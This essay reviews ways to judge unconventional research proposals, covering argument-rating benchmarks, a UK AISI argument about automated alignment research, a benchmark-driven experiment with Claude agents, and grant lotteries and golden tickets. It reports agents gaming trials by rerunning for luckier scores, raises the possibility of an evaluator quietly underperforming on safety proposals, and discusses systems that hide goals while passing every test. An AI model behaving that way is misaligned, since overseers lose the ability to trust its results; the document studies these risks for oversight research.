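Experts who disagree about a conclusion may still agree about whether an argument is good. For example, a philosopher can reject a moral theory and still admit that one objection to it is much weaker than another. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to test models on questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof. If this works, an evaluator could credit a good argument for a position that most experts reject, which is closer to what someone looking for dismissed ideas needs.

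The first dataset contained 951 critiques of short texts about AI safety, decision theory, ethics, politics and other subjects. Raters scored each critique on several qualities, including how central its target was to the text, how successfully it attacked that target and whether its claims were correct. They also gave each one an overall score from 0 to 1.

One text claims to derive a moral duty from two facts: Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique wrongly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when that premise only reports what she believes. A better critique points out that the moral claim comes in through the second premise, because "all her beliefs" includes her moral ones. Three raters scored the wrong critique between 0 and 0.05 and the better one at least 0.95.

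Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. It connected the critique with a "well-known fallacy" but didn't check whether the premise committed that fallacy. An evaluator that makes this mistake could reject a sound but unusual proposal because someone raised a familiar objection to it.

Cooper and colleagues scored the models by comparing how models and people ranked critiques of the same text. When a model put two critiques in the wrong order, its penalty was the gap between their human scores, so ranking a terrible critique above an excellent one brought a larger penalty than swapping two similar ones. Random ratings had an average penalty of 0.173, compared with 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model in that first test. Letting models reason before answering made little difference, possibly because developers mostly train that skill on mathematics and programming.

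Models may have done some of this without understanding the arguments. Critiques by language models were disproportionately weak, and the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising the style. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so the human ratings are mainly one person's opinion.

Emery Cooper's practice of rechecking ratings would be worth copying. She reviewed the critiques where her ratings differed most from those of the strongest models. Raters who disagreed with each other also discussed why, and could add a revised rating if they had overlooked something. With this practice, a difference between a model's rating and a person's could lead the person to notice an error, whereas TASTE only counts the difference as a wrong answer by the model. Raters can still miss mistakes on a second look, but rechecking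 takes far less work than running a research project.

The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques under the name LMCA, and it makes up 60% of a broader score for this kind of reasoning. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the other two tests, which count for 20% each:

- **ACCoRD** checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. A model shouldn't, for example, think that two claims are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone.
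- **DTBench** has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in unusual situations, such as when someone can predict a model's behaviour or when a model is dealing with copies of itself.

Epoch AI reports the correlation between the models' and humans' overall ratings for the LMCA part. Cooper and colleagues expect that even ideal ratings would score only about 85 out of 100 on this part, because human ratings are noisy. They estimate a realistic maximum of 91 for the whole index. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, 73.6, and scores had risen steadily since late 2024.

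The same model scored 51% on TASTE when predicting researchers' preferences. The scales are different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but being good at judging arguments evidently doesn't guarantee being good at judging proposals. One likely reason is that judging a proposal partly involves predicting how an experiment will turn out. Two people can agree that the reasoning is sound and still disagree about whether the technique will work.

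ACCoRD can test a model's judgement without an expert supplying the right answer. If a model rates a proposal highly but rejects every assumption that would make it succeed, its judgement is flawed, whatever experts think of the proposal. However, a model's judgements can be perfectly consistent and still reflect a mistaken view held by the whole field.

### When correction comes too late

In most fields, a funder who rejects a good idea delays it. Other people may still try it, and experiments eventually reveal which theories were wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at UK AISI, argues that alignment research can't rely on this. The argument doesn't assume that the AI systems doing the research are trying to sabotage it. It goes roughly as follows:

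1. Before developers deploy a more capable system, they need to estimate how likely it is to be secretly pursuing goals of its own.
2. They can't measure this directly, because it would be too dangerous to put the system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal.
3. They must then combine many such results, whose errors may be related.
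4. People make systematic mistakes in both kinds of judgement. AI systems trained on human approval will learn to produce work that contains the mistakes people don't notice.
5. If the final estimate is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

The paper includes choosing research directions among the tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. If this is right, neither agreement with experts nor their approval of a model's reasons would show that an evaluator is choosing well.

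The third step is why a rejected proposal can matter so much. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 10% chance that all the evidence fails together. A proposal to test the theory would be worth much more than an eleventh paper that relies on it. An evaluator that scores proposals one at a time could easily score the eleventh paper higher, particularly if the experts it learned from consider the theory obvious.

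According to the paper, errors made by AI systems doing research will probably be harder to catch than those made by human researchers. Reviewers may not recognise mistakes that no person would make, and AI systems can produce more work than people have time to check. Similar models are also likely to make the same errors, as models often did in the comparisons by Kim and colleagues.

Its historical evidence is less convincing. The main example is the aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. This shows that a whole field can be wrong, but not how often this happens, and physicists did eventually correct the mistake. The argument depends more on whether alignment researchers would also have the chance to correct theirs. At present they often do, and the paper accepts that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. The worry is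 that later systems might behave well in every test people know how to run.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more hopeful answer in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, written before the UK AISI paper. He proposes starting with work that people can check, such as experiments that other researchers can repeat and proofs that people or software can verify. A large amount of reliable automated work of this kind could improve the methods for supervising AI and help people better understand how it generalises. They would then be in a better position to trust AI with the conceptual questions.

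For evaluators, this would mean first training and testing them on alignment experiments whose results they haven't seen. A model that can pick the successful method when most experts pick the other one has an ability that TASTE can't measure. The UK AISI researchers also discuss this approach and point out its main weakness. To know whether the ability carries over to proposals without checkable results, someone has to judge the model's performance on those proposals, which is the original problem.

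Breaking a judgement into smaller questions could help. For example, a person may find it easier to judge whether an experiment tests its stated assumption than whether it is the best use of a year's funding. But some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, and combining the answers is difficult if their errors are related.

Carlsmith's approach seems to me the best available place to start, because it at least produces evidence that people can use to correct an evaluator. How much it would help depends on whether the hard proposals resemble the easy ones. If an evaluator correctly predicts which training method reduces lying, that is decent evidence that it can judge similar methods, but much weaker evidence that it can judge whether a new theory of deception is correct.

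### Letting benchmarks choose

Some alignment problems already have public benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used these benchmarks to rank ideas by results instead of opinion. They studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and seeking power. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

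On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

- share = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore gets 0.5. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the shares from the three to five benchmarks for each behaviour, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve on at least one benchmark. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The best method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours.

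They also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had published on these problems. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the people couldn't. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it overstates how well their method works. But the study shows that when ideas are this cheap to try, a developer can test many that a panel would have had to choose between.

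The agents' opinions still determined which ideas they tested. In each round an agent listed a few methods, ranked them and tested its first choice, so a benchmark could not overturn its opinion of a method it never tried. The methods also varied little. For flattery, 98% followed the approach of one 2023 paper, and for power-seeking, 95% used the same general type of training.

In two further runs, agents could try a method only if a separate model judged it sufficiently novel. The winning methods scored 64 and 66 out of 100 for novelty, compared with 39 and 42 in ordinary runs. They matched or beat the ordinary winners on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. In longer simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on flattery.

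This experiment is tiny but unusually relevant, because it compares unconventional alignment ideas with conventional ones by their results. It suggests that the agents' usual preferences made them overlook at least some good methods. It doesn't support choosing novelty for its own sake, since one of the two winners generalised poorly.

The benchmarks also leave out much of what alignment researchers need to know. Chen and colleagues mention failures that are new or too rare to have a benchmark, and ones that appear only when a model works for days. The checks on general ability covered only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and could miss a drop of around ten points. Gains in the scores might also disappear after further training on other tasks.

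Ranking by benchmark protects unpopular methods that work, but it gives no credit to valuable proposals that question the benchmark itself. Suppose a researcher argues that the deception benchmarks don't measure deception, because models recognise the tests. That work might show that every method on the leaderboard is less useful than it looks, but it wouldn't raise any method's score.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 trials, mostly by repeating a trial in the hope of a luckier score. None of these trials produced a method reported as the best, but an evaluator that only gives opinions would leave less evidence of poor work.

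An evaluator might also do weaker work on safety proposals than on other tasks without disclosing it. Anyone who relies on a model to judge such proposals should therefore have people audit a random sample of its verdicts, including rejections, and check whether its verdict on a proposal changes when only the stated purpose is different.

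## Selection rules that keep some ideas most judges reject

A funder that suspects its judges share a mistake can change how it turns scores into decisions, so that a low score doesn't always mean rejection. Asking the judges to be more careful wouldn't correct the mistake. Several funders have tried such rules with human reviewers, and their experience gives some idea of what similar rules could do for AI evaluators.

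### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, experts remove proposals below a minimum standard and the funder chooses among the rest at random. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, did this in its "Experiment!" programme, which gave up to €120,000 to risky ideas in science and engineering. From 2017, a jury picked its favourites, and the foundation then drew an equal number from a drum containing every proposal the jury thought fundable. In the first of these rounds, the foundation received 594 applications and shortlisted 119. The jury approved 17 directly, and 85 went into the drum.

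Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, reports that the jury's favourites did no better than the projects chosen by lot: 60% of each group led to publications, and the groups did not differ in patent applications. This is a fair reply to critics who warned that drawing lots would make funding arbitrary, but a count of publications can't distinguish a breakthrough from a minor finding. The 34 shortlisted proposals that were not entered in the lottery also got no money, so nobody knows whether any of them was valuable.

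The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began a lottery for grants of up to £10,000 in 2022. About 60% of applications pass its quality check, according to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Applications rose by about 70%, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. The academy reports that 19% of applicants in the latest round got a grant, so a proposal that passed the check probably had about a one in three chance. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years were too few to see what the research produced.

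The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lotteries more sparingly. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) proposed a statistical model that estimates how uncertain each proposal's rank is. The funder accepts proposals that are clearly above the line, rejects those clearly below it, and chooses by lottery among those it can't clearly place on either side. The funder introduced this method in 2022, after the paper appeared, so the paper can't show how the projects chosen by lottery turned out.

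An evaluation of the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme comes closest to showing whether a lottery changes what kind of research gets funded. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre reports that selection depended less on applicants' past citations and more on signs of novelty than in the fund's ordinary programme. Citations to the funded work also varied significantly more, and about a quarter of grantees said their projects had not met their original objectives.

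A funder that wanted riskier research would hope for this result. However, 1000 Ideas also hides applicants' names, asks for speculative ideas and gives smaller grants, any of which could have widened the spread. A wider spread is also useful only if it includes some exceptional successes, and Vingre doesn't say how many there were.

One objection to lotteries is that they give money to weaker work. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that if every proposal above the threshold has the same chance, a clearly stronger one can lose to a weaker one. The Swiss method largely avoids this by drawing only from proposals that the scores can't separate.

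Some evidence also suggests that decisions near the funding line matter less than critics assume. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an Australian study of 620 funded grants, 59% of which would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. In another case, extra money let the US heart and lung institute fund 165 grants that had scored below its usual cut-off. Their citation impact per dollar did not differ significantly from that of 458 grants above the cut-off.

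The bigger problem for ideas that most experts reject is the threshold for entering the lottery. A lottery helps proposals that experts consider acceptable but unexciting, not those they consider unfundable. *Lottery before peer review* (2025) estimates that holding the lottery first cuts costs by 68% compared with conventional review, but the proposals drawn still have to convince the same reviewers, so this doesn't help ideas that most of them reject.

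### One reviewer's right to rescue a proposal

A "golden ticket" lets a single reviewer save a proposal that the others would reject. The Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder, has used golden tickets, which it calls "decisive votes", since 2017 in a programme called the Villum Experiment. Three members of a 21-person panel score each anonymous proposal without meeting. Each panel member may cast one decisive vote, and Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* states that the foundation tries to fund every proposal that gets one. Since the panel recommends about 50 proposals a year, decisive votes could account for up to about two fifths of them.

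The votes are scarce. Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider (2025), in *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*, analysed 2,041 applications from five rounds, or about 58 per reviewer per round. To be rescued, a proposal must therefore be one reviewer's favourite out of dozens. Reviewers could misuse the vote to help a friend, but this is harder because applications are anonymous and the foundation chooses panel members with no ties to Danish research.

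Most evidence about the programme concerns people's experience of it. *Fun and less fun funding* (Kjær and Høg, 2023) found that grantees enjoyed research funded by the programme more than work under ordinary grants. Madsen and colleagues studied success rates by gender, and a 2026 study that Wang describes asked grantees about risk. None of these studies compares the achievements of the rescued projects with those of other projects.

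American agencies may soon provide more evidence. In the White House memorandum *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, Kratsios and Vought (2026) ask agencies to consider golden tickets among other new ways of funding research. The National Science Foundation's technology directorate is already piloting them, according to a White House report described by McKenzie (2026) in *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up*.

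Wang tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang used several rules to choose which rejected papers the conference would have accepted if it had taken 10% more papers each year, then compared their citations after two years with those of papers chosen at random. To identify papers with one unusually keen reviewer, Wang used the gap between the two highest scores, adjusted for the average score and the number of reviewers.

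| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Average citation percentile, compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually keen reviewer | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

A lone supporter's enthusiasm was no better a guide than chance. Favourable scores were also common, as 62% of the rejected papers had at least one score at or above the level needed for an even chance of acceptance. A funder that just wants more highly cited work should apparently fund proposals further down its existing ranking.

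This is decent evidence against rescuing papers by score, but weaker evidence against golden tickets. A reviewer with only one ticket might use it because of something they know that no score reflects. Two years is also too short to detect late recognition. Percentiles hide the rare successes that golden tickets are supposed to find, because a paper with 50,000 citations has almost the same percentile as one with 1,000. Wang acknowledges that a rule could do no better than chance on average and still find more exceptional papers. Thirty percent of the rejected papers also had no usable citation record.

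The table also shows that filling the extra places by lottery instead of by average score would lower the average for those places by 6.6 percentile points, but the average for all accepted papers by only about 0.6 points.

### Favouring proposals that divide reviewers

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) explain in *Choose Your Moments* why a funder might prefer proposals that divide reviewers. Novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so ranking by average rating works against them. At ARPA-E, an American energy research agency, programme directors choose projects themselves and tend to favour divisive ones. A 2024 study that Wang summarises found no significant reduction in the projects' short-term performance as a result.

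But disagreement may be a sign of a bad idea. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) simulated reviewers who ranked proposals with some error, with larger errors for controversial proposals. Controversy helped weak proposals and hurt strong ones, as one would expect, since errors can mostly only raise a proposal near the bottom of the ranking and lower one near the top. Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern in ICLR's real decisions, where disagreement was associated with more acceptances among low-scoring papers and fewer among borderline and high-scoring ones.

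Studies give mixed results on whether disagreement among reviewers predicts later citations. One that Wang cites found no link, but it covered only 227 funded applications out of 2,063, and proposals that only one reviewer strongly supported had probably been rejected. Another found a positive link at ICLR, including among rejected papers. In Wang's data, choosing by disagreement beat a lottery on citations counted over three years, but did not clearly do so over two years.

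Even if favouring proposals that divide reviewers works, it can't find ideas that nearly everyone dismisses. The rule can favour a proposal scored 8, 2 and 2, but not one scored 2, 2 and 2, because those reviewers agree. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed no more about highly novel medical proposals than about others, so the rule wouldn't have corrected the penalty for novelty in that study.

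A better second opinion might come from someone whose mistakes differ from the reviewers'. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) used authors' rankings of their own submissions to ICML 2023, another large machine learning conference. Among papers with similar review scores, the ones their authors ranked high got significantly more citations than the ones ranked low. Authors know things about their work that reviewers don't, but they may also promote their favourites more.

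### Using these rules with AI evaluators

The AI versions below are proposals. Studies have tested some of their ingredients, but mostly against planted errors or expert opinion.

**Rejecting only for clear errors.** A funder could let a model reject a proposal only if it identifies a specific mistake, such as an invalid step in a proof, and a person confirms it. Unlike the screening at "la Caixa", this rule would not let a proposal fail for seeming weak. The AAAI system caught planted errors of correctness more often than errors about significance, which supports using models for this narrower task. But that test didn't measure how often the system would reject sound work, so the human check matters. The rule would also leave far too many proposals to fund, since fatal flaws ruled out only four papers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. A funder would still need a lottery or some other way to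 choose among the rest.

**Combining models that make different mistakes can catch more valuable ideas.** Suppose three models review a set of rejected ideas, and each flags 20% of the valuable ones and 5% of the others. If their errors are independent, at least one model flags 49% of the valuable ideas and 14% of the others. The extra models add nothing if their errors are identical.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. In Huang's comparison of disruption ratings, GPT-4o's ratings correlated about as strongly with those of Meta's Llama 3.3 (0.72) as with those of its own smaller version (0.71). The lowest correlation, between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 2.5, was 0.46. Measuring models' errors on work with known results would therefore be a better way to choose them.

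Wang's findings are a reason for caution here too, because a high score from only one model could be as uninformative as a high score from only one reviewer. But a funder can run the model again, whereas a person who has already read the proposal can't judge it afresh. A high score that disappears on the second run was noise, while one that persists may reflect a real strength in the proposal or a stable bias in the model.

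A funder could **score novelty separately** from soundness, then reserve some places for the most novel proposals that are sound enough. Expert opinion in TASTE gives this some support, and the results of the two novelty-filtered runs by Chen, Wen and Kirchner give it a little. Neither experiment shows how many places to reserve.

**Rescoring rejected work later** lets a model use what has been learned since the rejection. This hindsight leakage spoils a test of foresight, but it helps when the aim is to find good ideas that were missed. At AAAI's cost of under a dollar per review, rereading 10,000 rejected papers would cost less than $10,000. The expensive part would be following up the ideas that the model now rates highly. Papers rescued this way are not evidence that the model could have recognised their value earlier.

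### Funding a random sample of rejections

A funder can't use any of these rules to estimate how many valuable ideas it still rejects. Lotteries draw from proposals that passed a threshold, golden tickets go to proposals that somebody strongly supported, and rescoring picks out those a model scores highly. To learn about all rejected proposals, a funder has to fund a random sample of them.

Tracking what happens to rejected applicants is cheaper, and Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to build systems that can follow those who narrowly missed out. But the rejected ideas that go ahead are usually ones another funder liked, so they aren't a fair sample of all rejected ideas. Sending a random sample of rejected proposals to new reviewers isn't enough either, because the new reviewers may make the same mistake as the first ones.

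The audit measures the share of rejected ideas that are valuable, whereas the false negative rate is the share of valuable ideas that the evaluator rejected. Calculating that rate also requires knowing how many accepted ideas were valuable. Suppose a funder accepts 1,000 of 10,000 proposals and 200 of those prove valuable. If an audit finds that 1 in 100 of the other 9,000 is valuable, the funder has rejected about 90 valuable ideas, and its false negative rate is 90/290, or 31%.

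Because valuable ideas are rare, a small audit can easily miss them all. If a fraction *p* of rejected ideas is valuable, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is

- (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.01, a sample of 60 contains no valuable idea with probability 0.99^60, or 0.55. In that case, the funder might wrongly conclude that its evaluator misses no valuable ideas. With a sample of 300, the probability falls to 0.05.

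Even 300 grants give only a rough estimate. If three of the 300 prove valuable, the true share could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%, which puts the false negative rate in the example between about 9% and 57%. At £10,000 each, 300 grants would cost £3 million, more than the roughly £2.2 million the British Academy awarded in its latest round of small grants. A funder could spread the cost by auditing 30 rejections a year for ten years, as long as its selection process didn't change much.

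A funder could also sample rejected proposals unevenly. For example, it might fund one in five of those that at least one model liked and one in fifty of the rest, then count each success in the first group as five and each in the second as fifty. This finds more valuable ideas for the same money, but a single success in the second group would change the estimate a lot. Every rejected proposal must have some chance of selection, or the audit will miss the ideas that no model likes.

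Time is a harder problem than cost. If only half of the valuable ideas show their value within two years, an audit that stops then can expect visible success in 1 in 200 projects instead of 1 in 100. The chance that 300 projects include no visible success rises from 5% to 22%. Waiting ten years would catch more of the valuable ideas, but by then the funder would have replaced the audited model several times.

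Funders can partly avoid this problem by having each new model score the audited proposals and sealing the scores before the results are known. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) uses a similar method for its predictions. It records a digital fingerprint of the prediction file, which would reveal any later change, and compares the picks with random ones from the same candidates. A funder could check the sealed scores against results after two, five and ten years. The early checks would favour ideas that work quickly, so an evaluator that looked poor after two years might look much better after ten.
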